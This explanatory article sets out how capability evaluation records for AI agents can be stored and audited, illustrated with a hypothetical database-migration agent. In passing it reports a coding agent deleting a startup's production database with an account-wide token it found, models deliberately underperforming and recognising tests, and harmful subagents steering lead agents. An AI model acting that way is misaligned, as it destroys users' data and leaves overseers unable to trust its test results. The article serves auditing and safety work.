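# Stored records of capability evaluations for auditing autonomous agents

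## What a capability evaluation record is and what an audit asks of it

A capability evaluation record is a dated account of one assessment of what an AI agent can do, kept so that others can check it later. Before giving an agent a piece of work, a company may test the agent on that work or rely on a test that somebody else ran. Months later, an auditor may want to know whether the company had good reason to trust the agent. Without a record of the test, the auditor has to rely on people's memories and on how the job turned out, even though a job can turn out well when the company had no good reason to trust the agent.

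*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies uncertainty about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of agents as a barrier to their adoption. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, and a stored evaluation is relevant to those on traceable identity, auditability and validated deployment.

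### Agents, evaluations and records

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal in steps. It plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a database client, takes in the results and continues. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can change files, send messages and delete data directly. Definitions differ in detail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, set four conditions for inclusion rather than adopting a single definition. The system had to do most of its work without continuous human input, break a high-level goal into parts, have write access to a computer, and cope with instructions that leave things open. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and the Index accepted agents that still turn to a person for critical decisions.

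An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it plan, call tools and act in steps; *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among its usual parts. Changing the scaffold can change what an agent achieves with the same model. A useful test therefore applies to a whole agent configuration, meaning everything that determines how the agent behaves: model version, scaffold, instructions, tools, memory, settings and serving platform.

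A capability evaluation is a test of what one agent configuration can do under stated conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, automated benchmarks are particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Agents are harder to test than bare models. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the agent's reliability, the scaffold's design and the sandbox's configuration as extra concerns. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can act without harming real systems. The developer of the agent or model may run the test (a first-party evaluation), or an independent body may (a third-party evaluation).

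Each test run generates a trace, a step-by-step log of what the agent received, did and produced. An evidence item is the part of a trace, output or system state that an evaluator cites for a result. The results are estimates because no evaluator can run every task the agent might face. A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate may be. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true success rate in a stated share of repeated tests, often 95 percent. The two ends of the range are the uncertainty bounds.

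The record contains the agent configuration, the requirements, the result for each ability, the uncertainty, the evidence and the provenance, which is the history of who produced the record, from what, by which steps and when. Two cryptographic tools, digests and digital signatures, help protect the record. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

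In *EIO-Agents*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes one such record in detail, with fourteen fixed blocks and a digest of the whole record. Bousetouane's company maintains the specification. The proposal depends on distinctions that a score alone does not show. A hostile message in a trace proves that somebody attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed the message. A panel of AI judges may agree that the agent broke a rule, but their agreement cannot substitute for a tool call missing from the trace. Bousetouane also acknowledges that an auditor can confirm that a record agrees with its source files and still not know whether the test run in those files took place.

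Testing laboratories were issuing reports that identify the item tested, the method, the date and the result long before AI agents existed. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories, also requires the measurement uncertainty where it affects whether the item meets a specification. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, took a similar approach to software in its Evaluation and Report Language, issued as a Working Group Note in 2017. This is a vocabulary for stating who tested what, against which criterion and with what outcome, meant mainly to let tools exchange the results of accessibility checks on web pages. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured document that accompanies a machine-learning model and covers its intended uses and measured performance. Related formats since then include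 system cards, eval cards and audit cards. But as of February 2026, Staufer and colleagues knew of no comparable framework for agents apart from the agent cards in their own Index and its predecessor.

### An agent for a database migration

A hypothetical company is considering an agent to move its customer database to a new system. It assesses the agent on four dimensions, which are abilities or conditions evaluated separately. The agent must write migration scripts that copy and convert the data, detect corrupted rows, recover from a run that stops halfway without leaving the data fragmented, and stay within its write permissions by changing nothing outside the job. The company sets a requirement for each dimension, here a minimum success rate, before anyone knows the result.

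| Dimension | Required success rate | Tests passed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing migration scripts | 0.90 | 96 of 100 | 0.96 |
| Detecting corrupted rows | 0.90 | 46 of 50 | 0.92 |
| Recovering from a failed run | 0.80 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Staying within write permissions | 0.95 | not tested | none |

Turning these figures into a match result (met, not met or undetermined) requires a decision rule, fixed in advance, that takes into account both the estimate and its uncertainty. The rule matters because ten tests measure a success rate much less precisely than a hundred do. The record should also include the untested dimension, because an auditor who saw only the other three rows could not tell whether the company had overlooked write permissions or thought them unimportant.

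### Documents that resemble the record

Companies hold other documents about their agents that are easily mistaken for evaluation records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of many agents, with separate entries for an agent's capabilities, its authority to act, the confidence placed in it and the events of a run.

An action log records what an agent did in use. If an agent has moved three small databases without an error, the log is good evidence about those jobs. But if none of the databases contained a corrupted row, the log doesn't show whether the agent would notice one. The selection of jobs can also mislead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Somebody still has to compare the log with a requirement. The survey *Log Analysis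 for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that judgments of progress or quality do not by themselves establish whether specific requirements hold.

An evaluation record cannot replace a log of the agent's actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email that discloses too much. An auditor could not learn from any pre-deployment test which records the agent read that day or who approved the email. The auditor needs a log that includes the query arguments and the approvals.

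A model card describes only the model inside the agent that the company is about to rely on. Two vendors may build migration agents on the same model and cite the same card, even if only one agent has a tool that rolls back a half-finished run. A reader could not learn from the card which agent recovers from failure. Figures from Staufer and colleagues suggest that buyers often face this problem. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four come with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and 135 of 240 safety-related fields had no public information. The Index draws only on public material and correspondence with developers, so unpublished tests may exist, but a customer cannot rely on a test that the vendor does not share. A safety evaluation is also different from a test of whether an agent can move a database.

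A self-declared capability profile is a machine-readable description of an agent, usually from its supplier, that other software can use to find and compare agents. *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026), which describes one draft format, calls such profiles "Claims, not contracts". A supplier could list database migration with the support level "native", meaning full support, and give the agent the highest of five trust levels without running any tests. The draft explicitly allows this, and advises anyone making a consequential decision to look for a third-party attestation or formal audit that has not expired. A signed credential is stronger than a bare claim, but the sample in *AgentDID* (2026) lists scores, such as 0.75 for tool use, without giving a required score or any uncertainty.

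An agent can have permission to do something without any evidence that it can do it competently. In the spring of 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes car-rental software. According to the founder's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was meant to be doing routine work in a test environment, ran into a mismatched credential, tried to fix the problem, and deleted the live data with a single call to Railway, the firm's hosting provider. The call was technically valid. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, and Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any script.

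Neither account mentions a test of this agent on this kind of work, and the token would have worked whatever a test had found. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for reversing such deletions. Even an agent that has passed every test should not enter the customer database until someone with the authority grants it access.

### The decisions under audit

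An auditor may examine the decision to trust an agent with a task. The decision may come from a person, such as the company's head of data approving the migration, or from a system, such as a scheduling program that picks one of several agents. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can carry out the task within its explicit constraints and implicit intent. They separate it from reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, because an agent with an excellent reputation may still not meet the requirements of a particular high-stakes task. They also argue for stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database.

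An auditor may also examine the step at which an agent accepts a task, declines it or passes it to another agent. Suppose the migration agent passes the search for corrupted rows to a second agent. The 46 passes in 50 tests apply to the first agent's configuration, so the auditor needs a separate record for the second agent and needs to know on what basis the first agent selected it.

Such steps deserve a close look because current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. They add that sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, may make an agent reluctant to reject a request. An agent may also be able to do a job without knowing enough to judge whether another agent can do it, and for that case they suggest an outside verifier. Their paper proposes how delegation should work and does not measure how often agents misjudge these things.

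In both cases the auditor starts from a decision record, which gives the decision, its date and the capability evaluation record the decision relied on.

### The auditor's questions

With the two records side by side, the auditor can ask:

- Which agent? The auditor needs the exact configuration under test, and has to check whether the company deployed the same one.
- Against what? This means the requirement for each dimension, such as 0.90 for detecting corrupted rows, and the date on which the company set it.
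- With what result? A separate answer for every dimension, including those that nobody tested.
- How certain? The number of tests, the uncertainty bounds and the decision rule all matter here.
- On what evidence? For corrupted rows, these are the traces and outputs behind the 46 passes and the 4 failures.
- Recorded by whom? The developer, the company or an independent body may have made the record, and someone may have altered it since.
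- In force when? The record must have existed, and still have applied, on the day of the decision.

Nian and colleagues have a parallel list for auditing what an agent did after deployment: what happened, in what context, whether the record is sufficient to decide compliance, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One of their results also applies to stored evaluations. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, the rule is undecidable from the log, however many other events are recorded there. They concede that this "is not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definitions, but it matters in practice. If the company had stored "46 of 50" without the required rate, the auditor could not tell whether the agent had met the requirement, however many more tests were run. If it had left out the date, the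 auditor could not rule out that somebody ran the tests after the migration to justify the migration.

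## Identity: which agent the record describes

Evaluation records usually give the name of a product or model, but that name alone isn't enough for an auditor to identify which agent the company tested. Providers change the model behind a name, and two agents with the same model can perform very differently.

### Why a model name is not enough

Most companies use large models through a provider's API, an interface that lets one program use another, and choose the model by name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. If a company tested an agent on deepseek-chat in the first month and deployed it in the last, its evaluation record would describe a different model from the one it deployed, even though both had the same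 name.

DeepSeek announced those changes, but other changes come without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities that each model assigned to a single piece of output. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. The evidence is statistical, and the providers did not confirm the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

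A dated version name identifies a model better than a general one. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but their own evaluation reports often leave out the version. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version produced the results, although customers can call a version dated 7 August 2025. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its figures were the highest across several internal versions. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a call is the one in the evaluation report, so a company that records the version has to rely on what the provider tells it.

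The same model can also behave differently on different platforms. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and collection for evaluation results, reports another case, found by repeating published tests of Pythia-6.9B, an older open model. On one reasoning test, the published score was zero and the repeat score was low but above zero. In the published run, which apparently went through the hosting company Together AI, every answer began with a line break. The test software treated the line break as a signal to stop, so it cut each answer to nothing and marked it wrong.

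The same model can get very different scores from different test software. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, when tested with a program called HELM, and 48.8 when tested with the LM Evaluation Harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated such discrepancies and traced this one to the test software. A record should therefore name the test software and its version, although neither is part of the agent.

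### What a different scaffold can do

For agents, the scaffold is another source of variation. Batzner and colleagues compared results for two Claude models, each in two scaffolds, on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research.

| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
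| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |

Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1. It was much more accurate with Opus 4.5 but less accurate with Opus 4.1. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, which would make the gap 16 tasks for Opus 4.5 and 4 for Opus 4.1. The smaller gap could easily be chance. The larger one is unlikely to be, and it shows that a model's result in one scaffold may not hold in another.

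Sometimes changing the scaffold affects an agent's speed and cost but not its success rate. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw both reached 45.1 percent with GPT-5.4, but Codex averaged 378 seconds and $0.70 per task, while OpenClaw averaged 502 seconds and $1.00. A company with only a few hours at night to migrate its database would need to know the time as well as the success rate.

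### The fields to store

The record should store each part of the agent configuration separately, so an auditor can see which parts differ between the tested agent and the deployed one.

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version or a digest of the model, the name used in the call, and the numerical precision if known | Providers change the model behind a name, and hosts may compress it |
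| Serving platform | The provider or local software, its version, and any known filters | Platforms can alter or cut off the output |
| Scaffold | Name, version and a digest of any custom code | It affects accuracy, time and cost |
| Instructions | The full text, including any skill files | They tell the agent what to attempt and when to stop |
| Tools | Each tool's version and the description the model receives | An agent may recover from a failed run only because it has a rollback tool |
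| Memory | A copy from the start of the test, and whether the agent kept anything between tests | Earlier jobs can change later behaviour |
| Settings | Randomness, output limits, time and cost limits, retries | A tight limit can end a long migration halfway |
| Displayed identity | The name and labels that people or other agents saw | They may explain why somebody chose the agent |
| Permissions during the test | The accounts and data the agent could reach | They are not an ability, but they limit what the test could show |

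The company will not be able to obtain some values, such as a provider's hidden instructions. It should record these as "unknown" rather than omit the field, because an auditor might take a missing field to mean that the agent had no such part.

### Displayed and actual identity

An agent chooses which other agents to give work to partly by their labels. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those labels are false. In each of 1,890 tasks, a lead agent had to complete a job through four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal while the other three worked for the user. The researchers could change a subagent's label without changing its model. They hid the labels in some tasks and showed true or false ones in others. A label gave the model's name, its tier (top model or cheaper one), or whether it came from the same family as the lead agent.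 Eight models served as lead agent in up to three scaffolds each, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

For the eight systems on the OpenCode scaffold, the lead agent obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks with true family labels and 74.6 percent with reversed ones. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the agents' later actions, which the harmful response determined in 18.1 percent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones. Swapping model names raised the share of tasks in which the harmful subagent received some of the work, from 64.2 to 79.1 percent, while reversing the tiers made little overall difference to that share.

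The label may not account for the whole jump to 74.6 percent. Each risk scenario has 63 tasks, just enough to cover every combination of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult. The tasks therefore can't test each combination with all four line-ups of subagents, and in the paper's examples the line-up changes with the label. But labels probably do matter, because exchanging model names also shifted work towards the harmful subagent in all eight systems.

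The record needs separate fields for an agent's label and its actual configuration. Suppose a migration agent hands work to a second agent whose label names the wrong model. The auditor needs the label to understand why the migration agent chose the second agent, and the configuration to find the right test results. If the record had only one field and somebody copied the label into it, the auditor would look up the results of an agent that never did the work.

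Proving that a label is genuine does not remove the problem, because the label shows only which model is answering, and the leading agent still has to find out whether the answer is safe. When Mao and colleagues tested labels proven genuine with one leading model, MiniMax-M3, the measured harm rose in all three scaffolds, though in one it rose only from 16.7 to 16.9 on their scale. Hiding the labels worked better on most measures.

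### A number for the run or a fingerprint of its fields

The company also needs a way to identify the evaluation itself, so that a decision record can point to it. There are two common designs.

A fingerprint is a digest computed from a fixed list of fields, such as the model version, scaffold, test set and settings. Anyone with the same values can compute the same fingerprint without a central registry. This makes duplicates easy to find, and a company can recompute the configuration part on the day of deployment to see whether anything has changed. Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each model version by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can later confirm that the model is identical. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other hosts and providers in their sample.

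The other design gives every run a unique number and stores whatever else people know about it. Batzner and colleagues chose this for their collection because published results often lack important fields. If two different runs lack the same fields, their fingerprints may match by accident. A database that allowed one entry per fingerprint could also overwrite earlier attempts if a company repeated its ten recovery tests until the agent passed nine. Run numbers keep every attempt visible, along with conflicting results such as the two LLaMA scores.

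A fingerprint also covers only what its designers thought to include. Batzner and colleagues reran a test in which a model matches product descriptions, using the same input files, random seed and recipe as the published run. Both runs had 1,000 examples, numbered the same way, but no example appeared in both. A different version of pandas, a library for handling tables, had reordered the rows before the software drew its sample. A fingerprint of the recipe would have matched, but the researchers noticed the difference because they had a digest of each question.

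With run numbers alone, somebody has to work out later which runs are comparable. It therefore makes sense to store a unique number for the run as well as a separate digest for each part of the configuration and for the test questions. Separate digests are more useful than a single one, which would change if somebody corrected a typo in the instructions but would not show where the change was. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly keeps an object's lasting identity, revision and configuration separate for engineering files, and uses digests only to check integrity and find duplicates.

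### When it is still the same agent

When an agent's configuration changes, the auditor mainly needs to know which of the old test results still apply, and that depends on the change. Strictly speaking, any change makes a different agent, but a company that applied this definition would have to discard its results whenever it corrected a typo in the configuration.

A silent update to a hosted model is the most awkward case, since nothing under the company's control has changed. The company can request a dated version if one exists, and it can periodically send the model a few fixed prompts and compare the answers with stored ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this check as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same as before. The change could be further training, compression or new system instructions, among other things. A positive test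 means that something changed, though the agent may be no worse at moving databases. Until somebody retests the agent, all three of the company's results are in doubt, because each depends on the model.

An agent that keeps notes between jobs changes with every job. It may learn how an old system stores dates, or save a wrong rule that makes it skip rows. *AgentDID* points out that authenticating a long-term identifier doesn't verify the agent's current state. The simplest remedy is to start each job with the memory the agent had in the test. If the company wants the agent to learn, it should also test the agent after a series of jobs, and the record should state how many jobs were in the series.

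Two copies of an agent may differ only in their permissions, with one able to write to a test database and the other to the live one. Wang and colleagues keep ability and permission apart, and on that view the 96 passes in script writing apply to both copies, unless the permissions remove something the agent needs, such as access to the backups. The same does not hold for staying within write permissions, which the company has not tested. A test on a locked-down account would reveal little about an agent with a token for the whole account, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Each copy should also have its own instance number, so that nobody confuses their logs.

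### Carrying results across a change

Wang and colleagues propose a procedure for changes that the company knows about. It was written for agents that alter engineering designs and run simulations, but it would work for a database agent too. The company first lists what has changed, such as a tool, the model, a prompt or a source of knowledge. It then works out which capability claims the change may affect. A capability claim is a statement that the agent can do a certain kind of task on certain objects with certain tools. The company can keep unaffected claims if their old evidence still applies. It retests affected claims and any it is unsure about.

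Suppose the company replaces the tool that rolls back a half-finished run. The claims could then end up as follows:

- Preserved: writing migration scripts, if the agent never uses the rollback tool for this. The 96 passes still count.
- Revalidated: recovering from a failed run, if the agent meets the requirement again in new tests. The old 9 passes in 10 no longer count.
- Narrowed: the same claim, if the new tool works only on databases below a certain size.
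- Withdrawn: the same claim, if the agent does badly in the new tests.
- Unresolved: detecting corrupted rows, if nobody knows whether the agent relies on the rollback tool when it checks data.

Nobody should rely on a withdrawn or unresolved claim. Staying within write permissions had no result before the change and still has none.

The difficult step is finding out what depends on what. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues hid some of the links in dependency graphs. With 40 percent hidden, treating unknown links as absent missed 62 percent of the affected items. Treating them as present missed none and wrongly included fewer than one item per ten runs. Marking doubtful items as unresolved avoided both errors but left about three items per run undecided. Nearly all the doubtful items in this experiment were affected, so treating unknown links as present rarely included an item wrongly.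 It could do so more often in a real system with many harmless links. Wang and colleagues say they have not yet established the complete procedure for retesting an agent's skills.

The procedure probably saves less work when the model changes than when a rollback tool changes. The tool performs one function, but a new model may write scripts, check rows and handle failures differently, so every claim needs retesting.

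The old record remains a correct account of the old configuration, so the company should not edit it. Batzner and colleagues never alter an accepted record's contents. If a record contains an error, they propose adding a corrected record and marking the old one as superseded. A company can link its records the same way after a retest, so that an auditor can see what the company knew at each point.

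### The cost of retesting

Retesting everything after every change would be the safest policy, and it may be affordable for a small set of tests. The migration company ran 160 tests. CocoaBench has about as many, judging by the cost per task, and a full run cost between $111 and $342 in the comparison by Batzner and colleagues. Even a model that changes as often as deepseek-chat would need only one such run every two months. Staff time probably costs more, since somebody has to prepare databases with known faults and investigate doubtful results.

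Abraham and Bucknall suggest that providers match their response to the kind of change. Providers would do a full re-evaluation after a large shift in ability or refusals, update the documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and add a log entry when a component changes. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that providers could tune a model to the reference tests while it drifts in other respects. A company using an agent could take a similar approach, running all the tests after a change of model or scaffold, tests of the affected dimensions after a change of tool, and a few fixed checks before each job.

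Small sets of tests can be useful if they measure the right things. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compared several model versions and found that tests of specific risks revealed losses that overall scores missed. The study was exploratory and leaves open how to choose the tests and where to set thresholds when results vary from run to run. Very small sets, however, can miss a decline. If the agent's true rate of recovery from failed runs had fallen to 0.70, it would still have about a 38 percent chance of passing at least eight of the ten recovery tests and so meeting the required rate of 0.80.

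## Requirements: what the agent was measured against

The migration agent's success rate of 0.92 on corrupted rows would meet a requirement of 0.90 but not one of 0.95, so an auditor needs to know the requirement as well as the score, and whether the requirement was set before or after the agent was scored.

### Why the requirement has to come first

A company that sets its threshold after the tests can always choose one that the agent has passed. A manager with a deadline who sees a score of 0.92 may sincerely conclude that the job only ever needed 0.90. The company can also change the scope. If all four failures involved dates, it might decide that date fields were never part of the job and report 46 passes in 46 tests.

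An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a later edit can change whether a design is allowed. They put fifteen cases involving a mechanical bracket through a checker that decides whether a design may go forward. The checker allowed four and refused or held the other eleven. The researchers then edited the declared facts or the request in those eleven, and the checker allowed all fifteen, although nobody had rebuilt a bracket or run a new simulation. In one case the edit changed the intended use from fatigue loading to a proof load, which is a legitimate new request but does not show that the bracket suits the original use. In three others the bracket still had a hole 2.8 mm from its edge, where the requirement was at least 4 mm. Wang and colleagues do not count any of these as repairs.

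A requirement set in advance can still be wrong. For another experiment, the researchers sealed the expected outcomes of thirty tests. One described a rebuilt bracket as a valid repair, though the bracket had a hole only 1.8 mm from the edge. The checker also had a fault and accepted the bracket, so the case counted as a match. When the researchers fixed the fault, the number of matches fell from 25 to 24.

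A company that discovers such a mistake should handle it like an error in a record, by adding a corrected version with the date and reason for the change. In a set of 40 cases, the checker matched 28 expected outcomes at first, and all 40 after Wang and colleagues revised the rules, the expected outcomes and the checking conditions together. An auditor who saw only the final figure would rate the checker more highly than the evidence justifies.

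### The fields of a requirement

"Recovering from a failed run, 0.80" is still too vague to audit, because people could disagree about what counts as recovery. Wang and colleagues describe a capability requirement with eight fields. For the recovery dimension, the company could fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry for recovering from a failed run |
|---|---|
| Task type | Database migration |
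| Objects in scope | The customer database and its new copy |
| Operation | Resume or undo a run that stopped halfway |
| Preconditions | A complete backup and a readable log of the run |
| Expected effect | A complete new database or none, with no fragments |
| Invariants | The old database stays unchanged throughout |
| Tools | The rollback tool and database client, in the tested versions |
| Evidence needed | Traces of ten interrupted runs, and a comparison of the two databases after each |

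Wang and colleagues use the structure to check, field by field, whether an agent's demonstrated capabilities cover a request. None of the eight fields is specifically for a success rate, so the company has to add the required rate, the name of the person who set it, a version number and a date.

A requirement should state its scope as a range or a list that the auditor can compare with the tests. In the engineering framework, evidence that a cooling design works at flows of 8 to 12 litres a minute does not extend to flows of 12 to 14. Similarly, ten recoveries of small databases are little evidence that an agent can recover a large one, but the auditor will notice the gap only if the requirement gives a size.

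The expected effect is what the agent must cause, and the invariants are what it must leave unchanged. Wang and colleagues also distinguish allowed effects, which can't make up for a missing required effect. For example, tidying up log files after a failed run is harmless, but it doesn't recover anything.

Each requirement also needs a label showing whether it is mandatory. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that a system first reject every candidate that breaks a hard constraint, then rank the rest on factors such as cost and speed. If recovery from a failed run is mandatory, the system would reject an agent that can't recover, even if it is cheap and its scripts are good.

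How strict a requirement should be depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues say a delegator should consider features such as how serious a failure would be, whether it is reversible and how easy the outcome is to check. The company might accept 0.80 for recovery because its staff can start again from the untouched old database, but demand 0.95 for write permissions because a stray change could destroy data that has no copy. Even 0.95 would allow one job in twenty to change something it shouldn't, so the company would want access controls as well. The record should include these reasons, since an auditor may disagree with them.

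### Drawing up a complete list

Good individual requirements are of little use if one of them never reaches the testers. Wang and colleagues propose a five-step procedure for drawing up the list of mandatory checks. Applied to write permissions, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The requirement owner, someone with the authority to decide, names the requirements, their versions, the objects they apply to and the intended use. An agent may suggest additions but can't remove anything. Here, the head of data requires that the agent change nothing outside the job.
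2. Each requirement becomes one or more obligations, which are conditions specific enough to check. The agent must change no other table during the run, alter no user account and leave no other trace at the end.
3. Each obligation gets a checker, with a version number. This might be a script that compares the database's change log with a list of permitted tables. An obligation without a checker stays on the list, marked as unsupported.
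4. An audit establishes where each checker will get its facts. If the test database logs changes to only some of its tables, the answer for the others is unknown.
5. A reviewer freezes the list before the tests. Afterwards, somebody compares it with the checks that actually ran.

In the company's case, write permissions would remain on the frozen list with no result.

### The cold plate and the missing check

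Wang and colleagues illustrate their framework with a cold plate, which draws heat from a battery through coolant channels. The old design has eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide. In a simplified model with a flow of 8 litres a minute, it reaches 43.20 °C and has a pressure drop of 98.15 kPa. An agent has to find a design that runs cooler and has a lower pressure drop, without disturbing the ports and mounting points. It proposes twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide.

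| Flow | Temperature allowed | Result | Pressure drop allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 litres a minute | 40 °C | 39.44 °C | 45 kPa | 40.44 kPa |
| 9 litres a minute | 40 °C | 39.04 °C | 60 kPa | 50.07 kPa |

The new design meets all four limits. If the agent had tested only the lower flow, it would have had two good results and no evidence about the other two limits. The numbers are only illustrative and don't establish how a real plate would perform.

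The researchers found that their software did not check channel width. The requirements specified twelve channels 1.6 mm wide, but when the researchers built a test plate with twelve channels 2.4 mm wide, the software accepted it into a test version of the official design. It had checked the number of channels, the thickness of the walls and the number of mounting holes, all of which passed. When the researchers added a check for channel width, with a tolerance of 0.001 mm, the software rejected the plate.

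The requirements also cover the diameter of the mounting holes, which the software still does not check. Under the five-step procedure, the diameter would stay listed as unknown and prevent an unqualified pass, but the prototype does not implement the whole procedure. The test shows the harm an omission can do. How well the procedure prevents omissions in practice is not yet known.

An earlier audit of 49 designs that the system had accepted had a related weakness. The audit script could skip a check if a file or field was missing, and its reports listed only the problems it had found. As a result, nobody can tell from the reports whether every check ran on the 31 cold plates among the designs. An evaluation record should therefore list the checks that the agent passed as well as those it failed.

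Even a faithful reconciliation covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose some customers have asked the company to delete their data. If the migration agent recovers from a failed run by restoring an old backup, it could bring those customers' records back. The agent would meet the recovery requirement as stated but do something the company must not do. No procedure can guarantee that somebody thinks of this case, but past incidents are a good source of candidate requirements. The PocketOS deletion began when an agent encountered a mismatched credential, which suggests a requirement about what an agent does when a login fails.

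### Floors and ceilings

The requirements so far are floors, meaning that the agent must be able to do something. In tests for dangerous capabilities, developers also use ceilings, which require that the agent be unable to do something. OpenAI, for example, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

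Success is good evidence that an agent has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The agent might have succeeded with more time, better tools or clearer instructions, and even an agent that fails repeatedly may succeed occasionally. It might also have failed on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately underperformed in capability tests, and in which models recognised that they were being tested.

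Evaluators therefore have to set up the two kinds of test in opposite ways. For a floor, they should use the configuration the company will deploy, under conditions at least as hard as the real job. If they give the migration agent extra time or hints, they will overestimate its ability. For a ceiling, they should give the agent every advantage they can and see whether it still fails.

The burden of proof also changes. When preliminary tests of its Astra model left OpenAI unable to rule out the Critical level, the company scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. That is a sensible response to a ceiling, but being unable to rule out a capability is not enough to meet a requirement. A company would need evidence that its agent can recover from a failed run before it had grounds to trust the agent with a database.

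The migration company might want a ceiling of its own, for example that the agent can't log in to any other database. A suitable test would leave a stray access token where the agent could find it and instruct the agent to get in by any means. Removing such tokens before the job would probably be easier and more reliable than proving that the agent can't use them.

Staying within write permissions is a floor, though it looks like a ceiling, because it concerns what the agent does rather than what it could do. An agent may be able to write to the wrong table and still not do so. An agent that recognises a test might behave better in it than on the job, whereas with a ceiling the worry is that it would perform worse in the test.

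### Test conditions are part of the claim

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test of hacking ability so far. The test, called Zero Energy, uses a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for offices, network management and research. Unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, the designers left no deliberate way in. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without any login, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the research section's administrator password.

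GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A record that contained only "12 of 12" would invite the conclusion that the model can break into any well-protected company. The conditions, most of them set out in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), narrow that considerably:

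| Condition | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | The result describes the models' abilities, and the public versions may refuse |
| Automated protection ran, but no security team responded | It remains open whether the models could escape or outpace defenders |
| A router error gave the models extra access at the start | The result doesn't cover breaking in from outside |
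| Some Windows protections were off, and the patches dated from before September 2026 | A fully protected, up-to-date network might be harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Most companies' networks look different |

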